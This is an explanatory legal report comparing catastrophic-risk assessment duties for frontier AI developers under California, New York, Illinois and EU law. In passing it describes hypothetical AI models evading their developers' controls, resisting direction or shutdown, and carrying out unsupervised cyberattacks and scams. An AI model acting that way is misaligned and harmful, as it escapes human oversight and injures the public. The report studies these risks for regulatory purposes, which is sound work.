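# Catastrophic-risk assessment as a legal duty for frontier AI developers

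## The laws that require the assessment and the companies they bind

Catastrophic-risk assessment means judging whether an advanced AI model could contribute to mass casualties, very large economic damage or a loss of human control. The leading developers took it up voluntarily before it became a legal duty in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will phase in its own over 2027 and 2028.

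This legal duty is unusual in two ways. First, developers have no record of past AI catastrophes to draw on, as a fire inspector has of fires, because no known disaster on the scale these laws describe has come from an AI model. Second, developers don't fully know what their own models can do. They train a model on a huge body of data and then test it to find out its abilities, whereas an engineer designing a crane chooses the load it will bear.

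### Assessing, disclosing and reducing risk

The three American states use mostly the same legal terms, which California wrote first. Its law, SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to perform that many. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), warned developers that this later work could put a model over the threshold even if the original run stayed below it.

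A *catastrophic risk* is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A *framework* is the developer's own written rules for assessing and reducing these risks. The rules must also cover *internal use*, which is the developer's use of its own model within the company, often before release. A model that writes code for the engineers who built it could get around their controls before any customer uses it.

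People use the term "risk assessment laws" loosely to cover three different obligations. A duty to assess requires the developer to find out how dangerous its model is. A duty to disclose requires it to tell the public or a regulator what it found. A duty to reduce risk requires it to reduce the danger, or keep the model off the market if it can't. A company could fully meet the first two duties and still release a dangerous model.

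SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law does not directly order developers to assess that risk or keep it below some level, but a company that promises certain tests in its framework breaks the law if it skips them. The company must also publish summaries of its assessments when it releases a new model. Because the company writes the framework itself, the strength of the duty to assess depends a good deal on how much it chose to promise.

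European law is more demanding on this point. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate the risks. Developers usually show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety chapter is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Code, from here on). A developer that signs the Code commits to deciding, before it puts a model on the market, whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

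### From SB 1047 to the Illinois act

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Models Act (SB 1047), was tougher. It would have made large developers liable for critical harms that their models caused. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and turned to a working group led by three academics, one of whom, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against the bill. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, was surprised by how closely the group's draft report echoed the bill's principles (*California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, 2025).

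The final report, in June 2025, emphasized transparency and reporting. In response, Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July to focus on published safety documents. Until then, the bill had largely been about protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. He announced the change with the words "No liability." Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The trade changed what a court might have to decide. Under a liability law, the parties argue after a disaster about who caused what. SB 53 attaches penalties to a developer's documents and its compliance with them, so a company can face a dispute over whether it did the assessments it said it would, even if no harm has occurred.

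New York softened its bill in much the same way, but after it had become law. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

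The original act imposed a duty to reduce risk by forbidding a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's comparison of the two versions shows that the amendment removed that ban and the requirement for a yearly independent audit, and copied California's framework and definition of catastrophic risk. The provisions that remain New York's own mainly concern reporting and penalties. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research. SB 53 has neither limit in its text.

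Illinois then restored independent audits, one of the requirements New York had dropped. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require such audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 but delays the framework and the audits until 1 January 2028.

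National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) also puts the start of the public reports on new models at January 2028, but the statute sets no separate date for them, which would suggest January 2027. The difference matters less for risk assessment, because the reports summarise assessments made under the framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until 2028.

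California's template has spread beyond these three states. Connecticut's SB 5 uses the same thresholds in its whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this pattern, which it calls "reverse federalism", as the basis of a de facto national standard. In Utah, however, a Republican legislator's bill with the same thresholds cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

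### The European Union

The EU's duties are part of the AI Act, a much broader statute that regulates artificial intelligence in general. Article 55 adds special obligations for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now enforce them for new models, and must wait until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the obligations began, according to the timetable in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in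 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Code was published in July 2025, after independent experts appointed by the European Commission spent nine months drafting it. Signing it is voluntary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must still meet all the obligations in Article 55 and demonstrate compliance by other means.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were among the first to sign the EU code of practice. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also signed, that Meta declined, and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A less authoritative source, the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, states that xAI signed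 only the safety chapter and that the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign. If that is right, xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk but not those on transparency and copyright.

### Which companies the laws cover

| Law | Model test | Company test | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in training | Over $500 million in annual gross revenue, affiliates included | 1 January 2026 |
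| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | No revenue test | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 for new models |

In the American states, a frontier developer's revenue determines whether it must assess catastrophic risk. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish a report when it releases a frontier model. The report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not catastrophic risk. The full duties apply to what SB 53 calls *large frontier developers*. National Law Review estimates that this group probably includes no more than a handful of companies today.

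The computation and revenue thresholds are practical because the law has to settle who is covered before anyone knows what a model can do. A capability test would require a developer to do much of the assessment to learn whether it owed one. Neither threshold measures danger, since crossing 10^26 operations does not suddenly make a model able to help with a bioweapon, and a company's revenue has no bearing on what its model can do.

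California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The review criteria favour simple tests that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Computing power is a simple measure that a developer can apply in advance, since it has to plan and pay for the computing before training. It is harder to verify because outsiders rarely see a company's training records. Revenue serves a different purpose, because the legislature wanted the law to keep up with the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it.

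The revenue and computing thresholds can both miss developers whose models pose catastrophic risks. A start-up could spend a billion dollars of its investors' money on a model, earn almost nothing in the year before release, and owe no catastrophic-risk assessment in any of the three states. A developer can also train a smaller model on a large model's outputs, a technique called distillation, which passes on some of the large model's abilities using far less computing. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended act covers them only if they cross 10^26 operations themselves. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that it might then need to legislate again.

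The concern in Europe is instead that the threshold will cover too many models. The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of the American one, so a machine that would need three years to reach 10^26 would reach it in about four months. In a statement published alongside the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They thought 10^25 might have been right when the Act passed, when it covered a handful of models, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

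One figure counts providers and the other counts models, and one provider can have many models. Even so, the mismatch is clear, because the chairs wrote a demanding procedure for a few very large developers, and the threshold may apply it to companies well behind the frontier, whose models pose no risk specific to the most advanced capabilities.

They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, explore thresholds that take account of capability, and give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption for a particular model. They also asked it to declare that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. They believed the Commission already had the tools to do all this. California's threshold is slower to change. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update it from 2027, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only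 recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could still override, or *pre-empt*, all three state laws by passing a federal statute. The first serious attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

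The Trump administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and it cut states with "onerous" laws off from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed statement that federal rules impliedly pre-empt conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that the agency has no authority to pre-empt them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers these moves up to late November and finds no statute among them.

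The White House also wants Congress to legislate. Under its framework of 20 March 2026, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Read literally, this provision would override most of SB 53 and its two copies.

The House bills would override the state duties and replace them with federal ones. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would also have required large developers to publish a framework, with a definition of catastrophic risk very close to California's, and to undergo an audit every six months. The two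 introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers above 10^26 operations and would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state laws.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes the bar to "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

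SB 53 remains in force, and New York's act is on course to take effect on 1 January. If federal law set only a minimum standard, Illinois's audit requirement would presumably survive even if the federal one were weaker. But by the end of November Trahan had not released the full text of her proposal, and her outline does not specify who would decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one.

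## What the laws say an adequate assessment must contain

The three American states largely leave it to a covered developer's own framework to determine how thorough its assessment must be, while in Europe the Code sets the forefront of research as the standard for much of the work.

### California's ten matters

Section 22757.12, the central provision of SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters.

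Five of them concern the assessment and what follows from it. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on the assessment results, and how it reviews the results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside parties to check the risks and safeguards, and how it handles the risks of internal use. The other five cover the adoption of outside standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased models, the response to safety incidents, and internal governance.

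All ten items in SB 53 call for a description. The law doesn't set a threshold, name a test or specify how confident the developer must be before it releases a model. A framework explaining that the company hires outside testers only for biological weapons would seem to satisfy the item on outside parties. It is less clear whether a company could satisfy it by writing that it uses no outside testers, though the wording doesn't rule that out.

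SB 53 sets a low minimum for what a framework must contain. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a statement of principles with no procedure for assessing risk would arguably not count as one, but a protocol with little detail would. A framework that left out one of the ten required matters would also break the law, even if the company followed it faithfully.

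Suppose one company promises to run a study of every new model in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help, while a rival promises only a multiple-choice test on virology. If the first company runs out of time and uses only the multiple-choice test, it violates SB 53 by breaking its promise. The rival does not violate the law, even though both companies have the same kind of evidence about their models.

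This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. The legislature was counting on publicity to encourage companies to promise more, and wrote in its findings that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". A company whose framework is visibly weaker than its rivals' may have to explain itself to customers and journalists. But that pressure isn't a legal standard, and it works only if outsiders can tell a weak framework from a strong one.

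The item on outside standards could eventually make the requirements stricter. A developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a respected standard for testing models appeared, the statute would not oblige a company to adopt it, but a company that wrote it into its framework would have to follow it.

The findings also contain the closest thing in SB 53 to a general standard of quality. The legislature wrote that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. In law, due care means the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. A court might use the findings to interpret an ambiguous provision. But no operative section of SB 53 requires due care, and the penalty section does not list carelessness as a violation.

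### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company can still weaken its rules as long as it discloses the change, and the statute sets no standard for judging the justification.

During the 30 days allowed for publishing a change, the published framework can be out of date. A company could drop a promised test on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. For three weeks, the published framework would include a test that the company hadn't run on the released model. The company would argue that it had complied with the framework as amended, and the Attorney General would argue that the duty applies to the published version. SB 53 doesn't settle which is right. The report that accompanies a release might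 reveal the discrepancy sooner, because it has to summarise the assessments made under the framework.

### Statements made in good faith

SB 53 also forbids any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

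A statement has to meet both conditions. A company might test a model badly, sincerely conclude that the model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and announce this. If the announcement is false, sincerity alone won't protect the company, which must also have had reasonable grounds for it. The quality of an assessment matters most under Californian law for meeting this second condition, because a confident public claim needs more evidence to support it than one that admits the tests were limited.

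The exception covers only statements. A company that skips a test it promised has still failed to comply with its framework, even if it honestly believed the test was pointless. Its good faith might reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

Illinois copies nearly all of this, including the word "approaches". It adds an annual audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts with self-reported compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, however, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section that requires the framework. An auditor can therefore verify compliance by confirming that the company ran the test promised in its framework, even if that test is poor.

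### Europe's direct duty

Article 55 of the AI Act places duties directly on developers, so a company that wrote itself an undemanding framework could follow it perfectly and still breach the Article. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes *adversarial testing*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. Developers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use.

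The EU AI Act is also stricter about timing than the American statutes. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and for continuous risk assessment.

Article 55 does not specify which tests a developer must run and leaves that detail to other documents. One source would be European harmonised standards, which are technical standards written for use with EU law. A developer that followed them would be presumed to conform on the points they cover. *Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither a harmonised standard nor an approved code to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate.

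### The Code's sequence

Most of the leading developers have chosen the Code. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), named here after the Commission department that supervises these models, sets out a full assessment in four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that could come from the model, and write risk scenarios, which are descriptions of how each risk could lead to harm.
2. Analyse each risk, by gathering background information, testing the model, working out the routes to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
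3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If not, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

Returning to the first step matters because a safeguard changes what is being assessed. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, may reduce one danger but leave open a route the developer hadn't considered, such as users splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. The developer has to assess the model with the safeguard in place, but can reuse earlier work that still applies.

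A signatory must complete a full assessment before release. It must repeat the process whenever something materially undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, and generally every six months for its most capable models. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at *trigger points* it chooses in advance, such as reaching a certain amount of training computation or giving new users access. A worrying result can lead to a deeper assessment or a full one.

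The Code also requires a signatory to assess its own framework, usually once a year. The assessment covers both "framework adherence", which is whether the company did what it promised, and "framework adequacy", which is whether the promises were appropriate for the risks. It must also consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. SB 53 penalises failures of adherence, but it requires a company to reconsider whether its framework is good enough only during the annual review.

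However, developers set part of Europe's standard themselves. Signatories to the Code write their own criteria for which risks are acceptable, although they must justify them to the AI Office. The Code is firmer about how a developer measures risk than about how much risk it may accept.

### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

Much of what the Code requires depends on three terms defined in its glossary. *Best practice* means what developers of models with systemic risk currently accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. *State of the art* means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". *Appropriate* means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the developer uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

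Best practice alone would be a weak standard here. The drafters expected these duties to cover only a few companies. Those competitors would set the standard themselves, and a poor test could become best practice because they all used it. The state of the art is harder to lower this way because it also includes research from universities, government institutes and specialist testing firms.

The Code requires at least state-of-the-art methods for testing a model, modelling how harm could occur and estimating the risk. It applies a looser standard, "appropriate", to safeguards, to monitoring after release, and to the number and detail of risk scenarios. The Code is therefore somewhat stricter about measuring risks than about identifying them, which seems backwards, since a developer can't test for a danger it never thought of. The Code's *recitals*, its opening statements of principle, narrow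 this gap by adding that appropriate measures will "often" have to be state of the art anyway.

They allow an exception where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If a model fails even the easy questions on a cheap test, and nobody can get it to answer better, an expensive laboratory study would add little.

Because the standard is tied to the forefront of research, a test that met it in 2025 may fall short in 2027. The Code gives a material improvement in testing methods as one example of a reason to revisit a completed assessment. A changing standard suits a field that changes quickly, but it makes compliance harder to predict. The Code doesn't list the current state-of-the-art methods, researchers may disagree about which they are, and a company can't copy a technique that a competitor keeps secret. Signatories therefore have to keep a record of why they chose their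 methods, which the AI Office can ask to see.

### Proportionality and precaution

Two principles in the recitals affect how much work a developer must do. Under *proportionality*, scrutiny should match the risk, so a model with modest abilities needs less testing and paperwork than one at the frontier. Smaller companies may also use simpler ways of complying. The *precautionary principle* applies particularly where the scientific data are too sparse or poor for a complete assessment.

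Proportionality and precaution can conflict. Under proportionality, a developer should match its assessment to the size of the risk, but it learns how large the risk is by assessing it. If its early tests are superficial, it may find little and conclude that it need not look further. Under precaution, a lack of evidence is instead a reason for more care.

The Code draws a modest practical conclusion from precaution, which is that developers should consider where trends in adoption and research are heading when they identify risks. A company whose models have steadily improved at designing proteins, for instance, should consider where that ability is heading as well as what its present model can do. The recital does not require a developer to withhold a model whenever it is uncertain about the risk. Whether to withhold the model depends on whether the developer can justify calling the risk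 acceptable after allowing for that uncertainty.

### Why following the Code may not be enough

The Code is voluntary and doesn't replace the obligation in the AI Act. Its objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a company could follow every measure and still not be certain that it had complied.

Treating adherence to the Code as conclusive would also create a practical problem. The drafters couldn't foresee every danger from later models, so a developer could miss an obvious risk and still defend itself by pointing to a completed procedure. Because adherence isn't conclusive, the AI Office can treat it as good evidence and still ask whether the developer assessed and mitigated the risks its model posed. That question is harder to avoid because, under the recitals, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the purpose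 of assessing and mitigating risks.

### What New York gave up

New York's original RAISE Act, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to the European approach because it banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required large developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk.

The original act also set more detailed requirements for the assessment. The developer had to describe in detail, in its written protocol, how it would test for an unreasonable risk. It had to consider whether the model could evade control, and whether someone could increase the risk by misusing or modifying the model, running it with more computing power, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model. The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail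 for a third party to repeat the procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

California's vetoed SB 1047 used a related standard, "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law, which concerns how a company behaved. New York's original ban instead used "unreasonable risk", which depends on how much danger remains. Under that ban, a company that tested a model with great care, found that it could help to cause a massacre, and released it anyway could not use the careful testing as a defence.

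The ban had its own weakness because the act never defined "unreasonable", and developers and prosecutors could have disagreed widely about what it meant for a harm that had never happened. To stop a release, the Attorney General would have had to show how dangerous a model was before it had harmed anyone, using evidence held mostly by the developer.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed the testing details and the duty to keep repeatable records, along with the ban. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, Governor Hochul indicated that the changes would bring New York closer to California's SB 53. In the new findings, the legislature stated its intent "to create more transparency" and repeated California's hope that developers would take due care. Aligning the two states' laws lets companies write one framework for both and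 makes their documents easier to compare.

The amendment did strengthen some provisions. The original act prohibited only misleading statements that a developer made "knowingly". The amended act drops that word and adopts California's exception, so a company that misleads the public through an honest but unreasonable mistake can now be liable. The framework must also describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters. This is more demanding than California's wording, although a court might not give the difference much weight.

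A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. It could use that power to require more informative frameworks. Its authority to prescribe the tests themselves is doubtful, because the act mentions reporting and publication but not testing standards.

New York gave up more than it gained by amending its act. The amended act makes it easier to punish a company for misdescribing a model's danger, but it still allows the company to release the model if it describes the danger accurately and follows its framework.

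### Penalties

| Law | Must the developer assess the risk? | To what standard? | Must it act on the result? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, as its own framework provides | Its own framework; no materially misleading statements | As its framework provides | $1 million per violation |
| New York, original RAISE Act (since replaced) | Yes, under a protocol whose testing the act partly specified | Whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes; no deployment if the risk was unreasonable | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
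| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California, with a framework that goes into detail | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, from 2028 | As in California, with an annual audit of compliance | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, directly | State-of-the-art evaluation; the Code adds detail for signatories | Yes; it must mitigate the risks, and under the Code may proceed only if they are acceptable | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million |

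The European figure comes from RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance site, and the American ones from the statutes and bills. New York's amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%. It also dropped a provision that let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, which could have kept a model off the market.

California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold. Three per cent of the same revenue is $15 million. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million, while California's would stay the same.

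The American totals could grow if a company broke the law repeatedly, but the statutes don't explain how to count violations. If a developer skipped ten promised tests on one model, the Attorney General might allege ten violations and the company might admit to only one. In all three states, only the Attorney General can bring these cases, so members of the public can't sue under these acts over a broken promise.

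SB 53's penalties also apply only to large developers. The act prohibits smaller companies from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for doing so.

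## Choosing which harms to assess and mapping how they could happen

Under American state law, a developer's framework must cover only the harms that meet the legal definition of catastrophic risk, so each condition in that definition reduces the number of dangers the company must consider. The European definition is broader and much less precise. Under either law, listing the harms is only the first step, because a high score on a hacking test means little until the developer has worked out who might use that ability, against whom, and what obstacles they would face.

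### California's definition

The text of SB 53 in AGORA refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Because this list includes storage, a developer has to consider what thieves could do with a model it never released.

The risk must be foreseeable and material, but the act defines neither word. Courts usually take "foreseeable" to mean what a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated, so a company couldn't escape the definition by choosing not to look for risks. "Material" is harder to interpret. The act sets separate minimums for deaths and damage, so the word presumably refers to how likely the harm is and excludes risks too remote to affect a sensible decision. But the act gives no percentage, so two careful companies could set very different thresholds.

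The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the main cause. A model that helps a terrorist make a weapon can still meet the definition even though the terrorist chooses to buy the equipment and do the work. Trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in his equipment list, presumably wouldn't be enough.

The harm is large enough only if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if the cost of damaged or lost property exceeds $1 billion. Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data and stolen trade secrets count as well as buildings. It is less clear whether sales lost during a week's shutdown count, though they could be a large part of the cost of a cyberattack.

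All of this harm must come from a single incident, another term the act leaves undefined. If a model attacked one widely used program and the damage spread to 3,000 companies, a prosecutor might treat it all as one incident, while the developer might count each company as a separate incident.

Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
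- acting without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a person who uses a model to build a weapon, but its condition about oversight seems to exclude a gang that directs a model through every step of a cyberattack, however much damage the gang does. The attack would count if the same gang started the model and left it to work alone. A developer could therefore satisfy the definition by assessing only unsupervised cyberattacks and ignoring those that criminals direct themselves.

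### Information that is already public

SB 53 excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm, which adds little to the main definition. A third exclusion, which matters far more, covers risks from information in a model's output that the public could already find, in a "substantially similar form", somewhere other than in a foundation model.

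The purpose is to avoid holding a developer responsible for information that people could already find in a library. The reference to foundation models also prevents a developer from excusing its chatbot's dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

The act doesn't settle what counts as a similar form. Suppose forty scientific papers each contain one piece of a method, and a model combines them into an ordered plan and then explains to the user why his first attempt failed. The developer could argue that every fact was public, and the Attorney General could reply that the plan and the advice on the failed attempt were not. The Attorney General's reading fits better with the phrase "expert-level assistance", because much of an expert's value lies in choosing the relevant facts and solving problems as they come up.

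The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply if a model breaks into a network by itself, even if the technique was in a textbook.

A developer that relies on this exclusion needs evidence of what people can achieve without AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that as AI becomes part of ordinary operations, researchers will find it difficult to learn what attackers could have done without it. The paper suggests that the only way to measure the difference may be to recruit people and compare their performance with and without a model.

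### The European definition

The AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions, which the AI Office reproduces in the Code. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that depend on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum cost.

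Few developers could apply such general language consistently, so the Code specifies four risks that signatories must always identify:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* risks, where a model enables an attack or an accident, for instance by making a weapon much easier for malicious people to develop.
- *Loss of control*, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
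- *Cyber offence*, where a model enables large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*, where a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory also has to search for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones. It compiles a list of candidates under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights, using past incidents, information about similar models and any warnings from the AI Office. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to infrastructure, concentration of power, loss of privacy and harm to animals. The signatory then considers the nature of each candidate, such as how fast the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. It also considers the possible sources, which include the model's abilities and tendencies, the model's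 access to tools and the number of people using it. The search could end without adding any risks to the four specified ones.

### Four cases under both laws

The differences are easiest to see in invented cases. Developers would consider each case before it happened, so in California they would also have to judge whether the risk was foreseeable and material.

| Case | California, SB 53 | European Union |
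|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help to someone who releases a pathogen and seriously injures 200 people | Covered, unless the help was only public information | Covered as a biological risk |
| A model working without supervision carries out a cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of property | Covered | Covered as cyber offence |
| A model working without supervision runs scams that take $400 each from five million people, or $2 billion in all | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
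| A political group uses a model to deceive millions of voters in personal conversations | Not covered | Covered as harmful manipulation |

In California, the pathogen case depends on the exclusion for public information. The Code has no such exclusion, but it requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If an older, weaker model already gives the same help, that is no excuse in California, because the older model is itself a foundation model. In Europe, the developer might argue that its new model adds no systemic risk, although it would still have to assess biological risk to make that argument. If a model's bad advice accidentally caused a dangerous leak from a legitimate laboratory, the Code would cover it, but SB 53 probably wouldn't, because nobody was making or releasing a weapon.

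Both laws cover the cyberattack as described. If a gang had supervised the model throughout, only European law would clearly apply.

The scams meet most of California's conditions. The model runs them without supervision, theft by false pretence is on the list, and $2 billion is twice the minimum. But five million thefts of $400 don't look like a single incident. A prosecutor could argue that they were one campaign, particularly if one person started it with one instruction, though that reading would give the word "single" little effect. Under European law, small harms can add up, because reach alone can make a risk systemic. The scams could count as harmful manipulation, which includes deceiving large populations, and the Code also lists economic security as an example for the wider search for risks. The developer's best defence would be that scammers could do the same with a much weaker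 model.

California and Europe differ most on political manipulation. In California, a developer could leave it out of its framework because it causes no deaths or property damage and deceiving voters is not on the state's list. In Europe, a signatory has to assess it for every covered model.

SB 53 covers sudden disasters, while the EU's law also covers gradual harm and harm to political life. A company that sells in both markets could save work by preparing the European assessment first and marking the scenarios that also meet California's definition. Starting with the California assessment is riskier because it would omit at least one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice specifies.

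### From a harm to a scenario

*Risk modelling* means working out how a model could lead to a harm. The Code requires signatories to base this on their risk scenarios. SB 53 doesn't mention scenarios, but a company would struggle to justify its capability thresholds without explaining how a model above them could cause a disaster.

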